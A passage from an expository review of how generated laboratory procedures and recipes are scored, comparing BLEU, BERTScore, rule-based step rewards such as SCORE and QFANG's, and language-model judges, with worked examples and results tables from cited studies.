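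| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
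| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, so BLEU was only a few points behind models that companies train on large collections of human preferences. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave better agreement than either alone.

The quality of the references made a large difference. With references from the smallest model, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer. Gemini's references did worse than Claude's, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Most n-grams in a very long reference match neither answer, which obscures the difference between the two.

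Several references help because BLEU accepts an n-gram if any of them contains it. The cake recipe shows the effect. With the single reference "sift the flour with 5 g of baking soda and some salt", a model that wrote "grams" for "g" and a model that wrote "powder" for "soda" both scored 0.73. Suppose there is a second reference: *sift the flour with 5 grams of bicarbonate of soda and a little salt*. The step with "grams" now matches on all 12 single words, all 11 pairs, 9 of 10 triples and 7 of 9 four-word runs:

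$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(1 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{9}{10} \cdot \frac{7}{9}\right)^{1/4} = (0.7)^{1/4} \approx 0.91$$

The step with "powder" still scores 0.73 because neither reference contains the word. Adding a second reference separated the harmless change from the harmful one, which none of the formulas did with a single reference.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the *BLEUBERI* result carries over to procedures. Chang and colleagues broke down agreement by subject, using 18,219 examples with one reference each. BLEU did well on writing and code but poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They think this is likely because people can write the same mathematical expression in many ways, and chemical names and units have the same problem.

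Good references are also scarcer in chemistry. The patent records contain differing procedures for only about 7% of the reactions in IBM's final dataset, and the chemist in IBM's blind assessment rejected many of the existing references. Researchers could ask strong language models to write more references, as Chang and colleagues did, but if a generated reference used the wrong base, procedures with the same error would get credit for it.

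Chatbot answers are also easier to compare than procedures, because two answers often differ in many ways at once, while two procedures may differ in a single decisive word. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the answer with the higher BLEU score shared the correct figure and the language headings with the reference. Users also vote for the answer that seems better, whereas a chemist needs to know whether the procedure works.

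Results from other fields are mixed. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, found that BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores for 45 solutions correlated with blind human grades at 0.68 to 0.72. The graders used the same reference solutions as the metrics, which explains some of the agreement. *SWR-Bench* (2025), which tests models on reviewing computer code, found that BLEU agreed with experts' preferences less often than chance would predict, with a kappa between −0.41 and −0.35 (0 means chance-level agreement). The metrics' success with chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence about how they perform in a technical field where nobody has tested them.

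### Overlap metrics in 2026

Work on procedures in 2026 still uses overlap metrics, though in quite different roles. They are central in the work of Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ProcedureT5*, who trained models on IBM's patent data with extra copies of each reaction in which the starting molecules appear in a different order. BLEU is their primary metric. They also used it during training to decide which version of each model to keep. Some of their results are:

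| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Exact match | At least 75% edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's transformer | 54.70 | 67.86 | 3.60% | 24.74% |
| Same transformer, with reordered copies | 55.71 | 68.48 | 4.29% | 26.11% |
| T5, a general language model | 56.45 | 66.57 | 4.36% | 22.04% |
| ProcedureT5 | 58.46 | 68.46 | 4.82% | 25.89% |

ProcedureT5 beats the old transformer in every column. The choice of metric matters more in other comparisons. T5 scores nearly two BLEU points higher than IBM's transformer but does worse on ROUGE-L and at the 75% mark. Anyone choosing a model by either of those two measures would have picked the transformer with reordered copies over ProcedureT5, although it leads by only 0.02 on ROUGE-L.

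The first row also shows how a comparison across papers can go slightly wrong. Its BLEU and edit-similarity figures are the same as those from 2021, but Zhang and colleagues had removed 1,714 reactions from the test set, so they probably copied the figures instead of recomputing them. The effect on exact match must be small, because even if all of the transformer's 2,498 exact matches from 2021 were still in the smaller test set, its share would only rise to 3.69%.

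They also tested their models on 149 procedures from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal of reliable syntheses. People with chemistry training had converted these procedures into actions by hand. The best BLEU score fell to 40.34, and no prediction matched its reference exactly. BLEU alone could not show what had gone wrong, but separate scores for parts of the procedure helped. The score for work-up steps and their solvents fell by about 80%, while the score for reaction temperature hardly changed.

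In *ProtoAct*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use overlap for a narrower purpose. Their system converts written cell-culture protocols into actions for a laboratory robot, using a fixed list of action names and fields. They compute BLEU only on the values in those fields, such as a volume or a container. This avoids some of the problem with length, because a wrong number in a two-word field changes half the field. Their edit distance counts whole actions instead of characters, so replacing one action with another adds the same amount however the two are spelled.

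In one study, seven language models got average BLEU scores of 0.81 to 0.87 for the values in action fields on 20 protocols. Because the same value can be written in different ways, the study also used a score based on learned word vectors, on which the models got 0.93 to 0.98. It also used GPT-5.3 to grade the results. The study's published BLEU formula has no brevity penalty and the one in *ProcedureT5* does, so the two papers' BLEU scores would not be comparable even on the same data.

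In their study of single-atom catalysts, Suvarna and colleagues use overlap only as a first check, before a comparison of steps and an expert review. They had 565 reference procedures, too many to assess by hand at that stage, and wanted to know whether fine-tuning made the output look more like a procedure. BLEU rose from about 0.2 before fine-tuning to about 0.3 after it, and edit similarity rose from about 0.3 to 0.4. They state that these scores do not measure chemical correctness.

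The check was good enough to show that fine-tuning had changed the output, but it could hardly distinguish the fully fine-tuned versions, whose BLEU scores were all 0.31 or 0.32. The scores are also hard to interpret. Suvarna and colleagues cite a scale from machine translation on which a BLEU score below 0.25 means a poor translation and 0.4 to 0.5 a high-quality one. On that scale, the procedures that IBM picked at random would not count as poor, because their BLEU score was equivalent to 0.35. The catalyst researchers had to extract the steps and compare them to find out whether the right ones were present and in the right order.

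## The case for rule-based comparison of steps and meanings

Like word-overlap metrics, rule-based comparison uses a fixed computation, but it compares something closer to what a cook or chemist cares about. One approach compares word meanings, using lists of numbers that a neural network has learned for them. Another breaks both procedures into steps and compares actions with actions, substances with substances and amounts with amounts. Neither uses a model to judge the procedures, and a reader can trace a low score to the step that caused it.

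Low cost is a large part of the appeal of rule-based scoring, especially for training. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Thoth, a model that writes biology protocols. In the last stage, Thoth wrote five answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. With 10,219 questions and 15 passes through the data, these settings imply about 770,000 answers to score. The researchers considered a language model too expensive for this and wrote rules instead.

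### Comparing meanings with word vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore, the best-known metric based on meaning, for translations and image captions. A neural network called BERT turns each word of the two texts being compared into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "stock" gets one vector in a soup recipe and another in a report on share prices.

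BERTScore measures how alike two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. With all vectors scaled to length 1, a reference x and a generated text y, the formulas are:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y} x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x} x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

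BERTScore helps with paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can pair "foreign" with "imported" without a dictionary, and its scores agreed with human ratings of translations better than those of earlier metrics did.

The same mechanism causes trouble with procedures. BERT learns its vectors largely by guessing hidden words in sentences, so words that fit the same gap tend to get similar vectors. "Warm" and "heat" both fit in "___ the milk gently", but so does "cool". Sodium hydroxide and sodium hydride both appear after "add" and before a solvent. Opposites and related substances should therefore have similar vectors, perhaps as similar as those of synonyms. This is an inference from the training method, and tests on translations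 and captions don't show how large the effect is for chemicals.

BERT also splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. Triethylamine and triethanolamine probably share some of these pieces, while NEt3 shares few or none with either, so spelling can still affect the score.

Averaging dilutes a single error here too. In the twelve-word cake step, a model writes "baking powder" for "baking soda". If "powder" and "soda" have a similarity of 0.8 and the other eleven words match perfectly, recall is (11 + 0.8)/12, or 0.98.

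Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. A word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it:

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{references containing } w}{\text{all references}}\right)$$

A word that appears in 900 of 1,000 references gets a weight of 0.11, and one that appears in 10 gets 4.6, so an unusual reagent would count over 40 times as much as "add". Common words such as "water" or "heat" get much less weight, although an error in one of them can also ruin a procedure.

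Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the software's download page on PyPI, notes that good and bad examples get very similar scores even when the ranking is right. The developers' remedy is to rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. This makes the numbers easier to read but leaves every ranking unchanged. Random sentences from the web also give a very low baseline for procedures, which resemble one another even when they are for different reactions.

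In the Thoth experiments, BERTScore barely changed even when the accuracy of step counts varied widely. Sun and colleagues trained eight versions of the model with different ways of combining their rules. BERTScore ranged only from 97.59 to 97.82, while the share of protocols with the same number of steps as the reference ranged from 32% to 53%. Two versions both scored 97.80, although 50% of one version's protocols had the right number of steps and only 34.5% of the other's did.

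### How SCORE compares steps

Sun and colleagues call their rules SCORE. Thoth must output its reasoning, a structured outline of the protocol, the same steps in prose, and safety notes. Each step in the outline has one action, the objects it acts on, and parameters such as times and amounts.

An answer must pass two gates before it can score anything. The format gate requires all four parts in the right order, with an outline that a program can read. The consistency gate requires the outline and the prose to have the same number of steps, and at least 95% of the items in each outline step to appear in the matching prose. If an outline step has fewer than 20 items, the prose must therefore include all of them. A wrong protocol can still pass both gates, because they check only format and internal consistency.

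**Step count.** SCORE then compares the number of steps with the reference. If the reference has N steps and the answer has d more or fewer, the score for step count is

$$f(d) = \begin{cases}\cos\left(\dfrac{\pi d}{2M}\right) & d < M\\[4pt] 0 & d \ge M\end{cases} \qquad M = \max(1, \lfloor 0.6N \rfloor)$$

A matching count gives 1. A further penalty for wordiness reduces the score if the average step length exceeds 30.

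**Action order.** The order score is 1 if the two lists of actions are identical or if one is the other with some actions left out, and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues reason that a laboratory may repeat or skip some steps, but that a protocol in the wrong order is useless. They also tried a more lenient version based on the longest common subsequence. For the reference "harvest, lyse, centrifuge, quantify" (lysing breaks cells open), that version gives 0.75 both to an answer that leaves out "centrifuge" and to one that centrifuges before lysing. The strict version gives the first answer 1 and the second 0.

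**Objects and parameters.** The program pairs identical actions from left to right and compares their details. For each pair, with O for the objects and K for the subwords (words or pieces of words) in the parameters,

$$\text{Obj} = \frac{|O_{\text{gen}} \cap O_{\text{ref}}|}{|O_{\text{gen}} \cup O_{\text{ref}}|}, \qquad \text{Par} = \frac{|K_{\text{gen}} \cap K_{\text{ref}}|}{|K_{\text{gen}} \cup K_{\text{ref}}|}$$

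Par is 1 if neither step has parameters and 0 if only one does. The program compares parameters only if the object overlap is at least 0.5, on the grounds that the right temperature means little for the wrong substance. It also multiplies each pair's points by a factor m, which falls as the two steps get further apart. For step i of the answer and step j of the reference,

$$m = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \left(\frac{|i-j|}{N}\right)^{1.5}\right\}$$

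The total is

$$\text{SCORE} = \text{gates} \times \text{step count} \times \left[\text{order} + \text{average of } m\left(\text{Obj} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Par}\right)\right]$$

A perfect answer gets 1 × (1 + 1.5), or 2.5, which the researchers rescale to 1 for training.

### A pot of rice

Here is a short reference protocol in this format:

| Step | Action | Object | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rinse | rice | 3 times |
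| 2 | add | water | 300 ml |
| 3 | simmer | rice | 12 min |
| 4 | rest | rice | 10 min |

Suppose a model writes the same protocol but puts "drain the rice" after the rinsing, which most cooks would do anyway. The answer has five steps against four, so d is 1, M is 2, and the step-count score is cos(π/4), or 0.71. The order score is 1, because removing "drain" gives the reference list. The three steps after the draining are each one place late, so m is 1 − (1/4)^1.5, or 0.875, for them. All the objects and parameters match, so each pair is worth 1.5 before the position factor:

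$$\text{SCORE} = 0.71 \times \left[1 + \frac{1.5 + 3 \times 0.875 \times 1.5}{4}\right] \approx 1.67$$

The harmless extra step has cost a third of the points. The table below compares it with other changes to the protocol, treating numbers and units as separate subwords:

| Change to the rice protocol | SCORE (of 2.5) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 100% |
| 30 ml of water instead of 300 ml | 2.42 | 97% |
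| Vinegar instead of water | 2.13 | 85% |
| No step for adding water | 1.68 | 67% |
| Extra step for draining the rice | 1.67 | 67% |
| "Pour" instead of "add" | 1.50 | 60% |
| Simmering before adding the water | 1.44 | 58% |
| Two extra harmless steps | 0 | 0% |

SCORE detects ordering errors well. A recipe that simmers the rice before adding water loses 42% of the points, whereas the overlap metrics hardly change when a long text contains a reversal. SCORE also penalizes the vinegar error, although the same error in a ten-step protocol would lose only 6%.

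Much of the rest of the scoring is hard to defend. A protocol with a tenth of the water keeps 97% of the points, even though following it would burn the rice. Leaving out the water lowers the score about as much as draining the rice does, partly because the program averages only over matched steps, so a missing step doesn't lower that average.

Parameter scores still depend on shared wording. If the reference is "3 times", both "three times" and "2 times" get an overlap of 1/3. SCORE can also give partial credit for shared subwords when two objects differ. If the reference is triethylamine, this probably gives more credit to triethanolamine, a different compound, than to NEt3, which is another name for triethylamine.

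The penalty for "pour" is less serious in practice than it looks, because Sun and colleagues supply a list of allowed actions with each question, and a model that follows instructions will write "add". For tasks with four or more actions, they mix one to four wrong actions into the list so that it reveals less about the reference. The list still reveals a good deal, and a scientist planning a new experiment would not have one.

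### When more detail scores nothing

The step-count rule matters a great deal for how models compare. Sun and colleagues tested models on about 600 questions, mostly reporting the parts of SCORE as separate measures:

| Model | Same number of steps | Identical action list | Objects and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoth | 53.0 | 25.5 | 46.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, from which they built Thoth | 24.3 | 11.2 | 28.9 |
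| GPT-5 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 27.8 |

GPT-5 probably knows more about laboratory work than an untrained model with 8 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results of reasoning models to overlong procedures that don't suit a laboratory. Some of the protocols may well be too long. But Thoth had trained on thousands of protocols in the same style, with SCORE as its reward, so it could learn how much detail the references contain, while GPT-5 had to guess.

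One of the researchers' own examples shows the difficulty. The question asks for the steps for "fixing and staining" small clusters of cells before microscopy, but the reference answer leaves out staining. Its four steps are to wash the cells, remove the liquid, fix the cells and wash them again. Grok 4 answered with 13 steps, including staining with antibodies, and OpenAI's o1 gave 19. The researchers present both as cases of overthinking. Under the step-count rule, any answer with six or more steps gets zero, so both would get zero regardless of their content.

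A cap on length prevents a model from matching most references by listing every plausible step. But it treats the reference's level of detail as correct, and one good protocol can easily divide the same work into twice as many steps as another.

### QFANG's reward for each step

Liu and colleagues used a simpler scheme to train QFANG, their model for chemical procedures. The program compares the first generated step with the first reference step, the second with the second, and so on. Each step earns points in up to four stages:

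| What the program checks | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | −1 if the step isn't a valid action, and scoring stops there; otherwise 0 |
| Action type | 1 if it matches the reference; otherwise 0, and scoring stops there |
| Necessary parameters | 0 to 1, the average quality of the matches |
| Optional parameters | 0 to 1, the average quality of the matches |

A perfect step is worth 3 points. Necessary parameters define what the operation does and leave little room for variation, while optional ones can often differ without changing it. In an Add step, for example, the substance would presumably be necessary and the method of adding it optional. This distinction lets a designer build some chemical judgment into the rules, which BLEU does not allow.

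Rule-based comparison still has the problem of averaging. In a ten-step procedure worth 30 points, writing NaOH in place of NaH would lose at most the one point for necessary parameters, or 3.3% of the total. The same error in a 120-word text lowers the BLEU-4 score by about 2%.

Comparing by position is also harsher than SCORE's pairing of actions. Under QFANG's rules, the rice protocol with the extra draining step would get 3 points for the rinsing. The next three steps would get nothing, because "drain" lines up with "add", "add" with "simmer" and "simmer" with "rest". The protocol would get 3 points out of 12 and a penalty for the fifth step.

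Liu and colleagues adjust that penalty during training because they found that a fixed penalty could push the model towards procedures that were too long if it was small, or too short if it was large. They set it so that the average reward at each position in the batch is zero. For example, if 30 procedures earn a total of 45 points for a fifth step, and ten others have a fifth step that their references lack, each of those ten loses 4.5 points. They also give a bonus for action types that the model uses much less often than the references do, since the model might otherwise favour the actions that are easiest to get right.

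Treating a synonymous action as wrong is easier to justify in training than in a comparison between models. QFANG can learn the conventions of its references, such as when to write Quench rather than Add, and after that the strictness lowers its reward only slightly. Another company's model, judged by the same rules, would lose points for not following conventions it was never trained on. Liu and colleagues used the reward only for training.

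They did include one step-based measure in their evaluation. Seq-O compares the sequences of action verbs and ignores the details:

| Method | BLEU-4 | Seq-O |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 39.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o, shown one similar procedure | 29.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5, shown one similar procedure | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| QFANG, best version | 61.3 | 70.9 |

GPT-5 scores much higher than the nearest-neighbour method on BLEU-4 but lower on Seq-O. Copying the procedure for a similar reaction apparently gets the sequence of operations about right, even when much of the rest of the text is wrong. GPT-4o's score of 6.1 is so low that it probably reflects trouble with the format as much as with chemistry.

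### Separate scores for ingredients, amounts and times

SCORE and QFANG's reward both add their parts into one number. Keeping the parts separate makes it easier to see what went wrong, and Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza (2026), in *Losses that Cook*, do this for recipes. They trained small models on pasta, rice and sandwich recipes and scored them with these measures:

- **Ingredient recall:** the share of the reference's ingredients that the generated recipe includes.
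- **Quantity precision:** how accurate the amounts are, counting only the ingredients that the recipe got right.
- **Action precision:** how many of the generated cooking verbs, such as "boil" or "fry", are correct.
- **Action and step edit distance:** the number of edits between the two lists, counted in whole items instead of characters. The first compares the actions alone, and the second compares whole steps with their times and temperatures.
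- **Time and temperature precision:** how accurate the durations and temperatures in the instructions are.

Suppose the reference for a carbonara has 200 g of pasta, 100 g of pecorino, 3 egg yolks and 140 g of guanciale (cured pork cheek). A model writes 200 g of pasta, 100 g of parmesan, 3 yolks and 70 g of guanciale. If ingredients must match by name, recall is 3/4 because the pecorino is missing. Quantity precision is 2/3 because one of the three matching ingredients, the guanciale, has the wrong amount. Readers need both scores, because a recipe with only the 200 g of pasta would have perfect quantity precision.

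The results show how much a single score can hide:

| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-4B, standard training | Qwen3-4B, two extra training objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 88.5 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| Ingredient recall | 37.5 | 36.0 | 47.1 |
| Quantity precision | 44.5 | 50.9 | 65.1 |
| Action precision | 43.8 | 45.1 | 57.6 |
| Time precision | 36.9 | 52.1 | 62.0 |
| Temperature precision | 76.9 | 61.9 | 67.9 |
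| Action distance (lower is better) | 36.2 | 37.8 | 30.5 |
| Step distance (lower is better) | 48.6 | 39.5 | 34.1 |

The first two models are 0.3 points apart on BERTScore, but Gemini is 15 points better on temperatures and 15 points worse on times. These differences matter for ingredients such as chicken, which can be unsafe to eat if undercooked.

These measures also handle units much better than overlap metrics. A program converts ingredient amounts to grams, millilitres or a count, temperatures to Celsius, and durations to minutes, so "10–12 minutes" becomes 11. Some conversions, such as those for a can or a spoonful, are only estimates.

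The computation isn't entirely mechanical, because a language model has to do the extraction. Ottoborgo and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and compared its output with Gemini 2.0's on 60 recipes. People checked Gemini's output on 20 of these, which also gave an indirect human check on Qwen3-4B. Agreement, measured by F1 (which combines precision and recall), was above 91% for every kind of item. Using Gemini for the extraction instead changed most of the measures by about one point, and by nearly the same amount for both models being compared, so their ranking stayed the same. Ottoborgo and colleagues warn that extraction can still fail on paraphrases and unusual cooking terms. Twenty recipes from three kinds of dish are also a fairly small basis for trusting it elsewhere.

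Relying on a single reference remains a problem. In the example above, parmesan counts as a missing pecorino, yet one training question in *Losses that Cook* gives parmesan as the best substitute for pecorino in a carbonara. Another gives 200 g of pasta for two people, and a third gives 400 g of spaghetti for two. A model that learned either amount could lose points against a reference with the other.

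### Rules that need no reference

Some rules avoid this problem by checking a recipe against the request instead of against another recipe. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation*, Vij, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a dish name and a list of ingredients. One of their measures is the share of those ingredients that the instructions use. Their other measures assess how detailed the steps are, whether they follow a logical order, and whether times and temperatures fall within a sensible range for the cooking method.

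Rule-based comparison suits tasks where the right answer should differ from the recorded one. Vij and colleagues asked models to replace milk, eggs or fish in recipes for people with allergies. A score based on the original recipe would fall with every successful replacement.

But a recipe can pass such checks without being any good. Training a model called Phi-2 on recipes raised its score for detailed steps from 0.79 to 0.99, almost the maximum, while the share of ingredients it used fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Its instructions became elaborate but left out most of the ingredients.

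Chemistry allows a few exact checks of this kind. Liu and colleagues say that future versions of their reward may test whether a substance's mass agrees with the number of moles. QFANG's sample procedure calls for 3.95 g, or 45.3 mmol, of manganese dioxide. At a molar mass of about 87 g/mol, 3.95 g is about 45.4 mmol, which matches the stated amount to within rounding. The check works however the procedure is worded, but it doesn't show whether manganese dioxide is the right reagent.

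## The case for language models as judges

A rule only covers cases its designer anticipated. Someone has to list NEt3 as another name for triethylamine, or decide in advance that draining rice after rinsing it does no harm. Supporters of model judges argue that a capable language model has learned most of this from its training text, so it can compare the actions a chemist would take under two procedures, however they are worded. It can also do this for far more procedures than any group of experts could grade.

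Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-Synth*, provide some evidence that language models can match names that string comparison misses. They used language models to extract synthesis procedures from materials science papers, and had to match the names experts wrote down with the names the models extracted. For example, "HA" and "Ca10(PO4)6(OH)2" both mean hydroxyapatite, a mineral found in bone, but their edit similarity is 0.07. String comparison alone found between 39 and 48 matches for each of the four judges they were testing. When a language model tried to match the remaining names, the totals rose to between 75 and 93.

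An expert then checked samples of the model's work. All 19 high-confidence matches were right, as were 15 of 19 medium-confidence matches. Of 13 pairs the model had not proposed, 4 were the same material. Some wrong matches left out part of a material. For example, the model matched LaAlO3/SrTiO3, which combines two compounds, with LaAlO3 alone. The model was therefore much better than string comparison at recognising equivalent names, but it still merged some different materials.

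The claim about scale is easier to accept. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft had OpenAI's o3 grade about 80,000 reactions, each written in both their own action format and OpenExp's, and stopped there only because of limits on how fast they could send requests. At five minutes per reaction, a chemist would need more than three years of full-time work to grade that many.

### QFANG's judge and its control test

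For QFANG's procedures, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, with its reasoning set to high. GPT-5 receives the reference as the gold standard, the generated procedure and a rubric worth 100 points:

| Category | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 40 | The core transformation and the proportions of the reactants |
| Work-up and purification | 30 | How the chemist separates the product |
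| Conditions | 20 | Solvents and reagents |
| Safety and modern practice | 10 | Deductions for outdated and toxic components |

Safety carries only a tenth of the points. The prompt also takes off points if a procedure departs from the required machine-readable format.

To test the judge, the researchers altered reference procedures in known ways and had GPT-5 grade the results:

| Change to the reference | Score |
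|---|---|
| Harmless changes, such as "MeOH" for "methanol" | 90.5 |
| Two critical steps in the wrong order | 39.7 |
| A key reagent replaced with a nonsensical one | 39.1 |
| Wrong reagent and wrong order | 26.8 |

GPT-5 took off about 51 points more for a wrong reagent than for harmless rewording, whereas overlap metrics often penalise the rewording more.

The rubric category that covers reagents is worth only 20 points, so at least 31 of the points lost in that drop must have come from other categories. GPT-5 apparently treated the wrong reagent as damage to the whole procedure, which a score that averages over words or steps can't do.

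The 90.5 is harder to interpret because GPT-5 may have taken off points for the harmless changes or for real faults in the patents. A score for unaltered references would help show which, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

The control test also leaves out the errors that matter most in practice. A nonsensical reagent is a gross error, and GPT-5 could compare it with the correct one in the reference. A language model that gets a procedure wrong is more likely to choose a plausible reagent, such as the wrong base from a familiar family. Replacing NaH with NaOH, the researchers' own example of a dangerous failure, would have been a harder test. The researchers also don't report separate tests for a wrong quantity, a missing step or a missing nitrogen atmosphere.

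In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) separated gross corruptions from subtle ones when they tested judges of scientific answers. One gross corruption adds a basketball result to an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean. They found the four open models they tested "unexpectedly fragile" as judges and attributed part of the problem to an optimism bias, a tendency to respond positively instead of critically. Those models are much weaker than GPT-5, so the result is a reason to test for subtle errors but little evidence of how many GPT-5 would miss.

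Liu and colleagues call GPT-5 an "expert-level" judge, but they don't report that chemists checked its scores for QFANG, and they don't state how many procedures it graded. The evidence that GPT-5 can judge procedures comes from the control test.

### When the judge is also a contestant

GPT-5 was also one of the models that QFANG competed against. The judge's ranking agrees with BLEU-4's:

| Model | BLEU-4 | GPT-5's score |
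|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shown three similar procedures | 54.4 | 67.8 |
| QFANG, 8 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 72.3 |
| QFANG, 32 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 59.7 | 74.2 |
| QFANG, 8 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 78.2 |

Language models often favour their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this for judges that decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

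$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of failed criteria the judge passes in its own answers}}{\text{average share it passes in unrelated models' answers}}$$

On programming problems, where tests settle whether the code works, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right. Its self-preference ratio was about 20, where 1 means no self-preference, but this makes the bias look worse than it is because the ratio compares two small error rates. On medical conversations, the ratio was 1.5, and GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of about 4 points out of 100 relative to a majority vote of five models.

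If this bias led GPT-5 to give its own procedures a few extra points, QFANG's real lead is larger than 10.4 points. The bias could still distort the comparison among the other models, since GPT-4o and o4-mini also come from OpenAI and judges sometimes favour related models.

The deduction for format probably also helped QFANG, which trained on hundreds of thousands of procedures in the required format, while GPT-5 saw at most three examples. The paper doesn't report how many points GPT-5 lost this way. QFANG probably benefited from the selection of its training data too. The researchers had another language model, Qwen3-235B, score each procedure on its reaction, work-up, conditions and safety, and favoured those with an average of at least 5 out of 10 and no score below 3. The judge's rubric uses the same four headings, so QFANG learned from procedures selected for much the same qualities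 that GPT-5 rewards as the judge.

### When a good procedure differs from the reference

A model judge can allow for different wording, but it must still score procedures that differ from the reference in substance. Liu and colleagues describe a patent in their training data that uses a four-fold excess of one reactant and reports a yield of only 4%. QFANG generated a procedure that uses much less of that reactant and adds a catalyst. The researchers consider it better, although they don't report testing it in a laboratory. A judge that treats the patent as the gold standard may mark the new procedure down for these differences.

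*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers to factual questions that a dataset's reference-based labels counted as wrong but human annotators judged correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error.

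Some judges have the opposite problem and ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

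Following the reference helps a judge only when the reference is right. Many patent references are faulty, and many of those faults would presumably affect the scores of a judge that follows the reference as closely as GPT-5 does. However, the questions that Lee and colleagues used have short answers, and GPT-5 may use its own knowledge more when a long procedure can be interpreted in more than one way.

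*Do Before You Judge* (2025) notes that, without a reference, judges are better at confirming right answers than at identifying wrong ones. It has the judge answer the question first and use that answer as the reference. This improved grading considerably when the judge's answer was right, but made it worse when the answer was wrong. For example, a model that can't identify which base a reaction needs can't reliably correct another model's choice.

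### Grading one criterion at a time

Writing a rubric for each task makes grading less dependent on a single reference text. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a test developed at Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, takes this approach. It has 149 tasks drawn from 96 published protocols, each based on a change that a scientist made to a protocol for a real experiment. The model receives the protocol and a question about adapting or checking it, and answers in free text.

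Each task's rubric lists what a correct answer must address, including the later steps that a change affects, so an answer can earn full marks without resembling what the original scientist wrote. At least two scientists, each with a PhD and three or more years of laboratory experience, reviewed every task and its rubric. But most of the answers are advice about a protocol, and only 14 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure.

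GPT-5.6 Terra grades each criterion in a separate request and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. With a weight $w_k$ and a score $s_k$ for each criterion, the result is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{2\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose someone asks how to adapt a bread recipe to a tin half the size. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to halving the ingredients, 3 to shortening the baking time and 2 to checking that the centre is done. An answer that halves the ingredients, is vague about the time and never mentions the centre gets 2, 1 and 0 out of 2 on these criteria. Its overall score is (5 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0)/20, or 0.65, and the user can see that it lost 3 of the 20 points on baking time and 4 on the centre.

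Grading each criterion separately also avoids one effect of the order in which criteria are presented. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models grade stories and news summaries on several criteria in one prompt. Changing only the order of the criteria moved the average score for a criterion by up to 0.8 on a five-point scale. QFANG's judge receives all four categories together, so it could have this problem, although Xu and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT-5.

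The order in which the possible scores are listed also affects the grade, even when each answer is graded separately. Xu and colleagues rotated the list of five scores so that each appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would have picked each position about 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Averaging over ten orders instead of using one fixed order changed which of four answers scored best for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Averaging over three orders took three times as much computation as a single grading and gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human graders that ten orders gave.

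Grading criteria separately may have a small drawback, since Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them.

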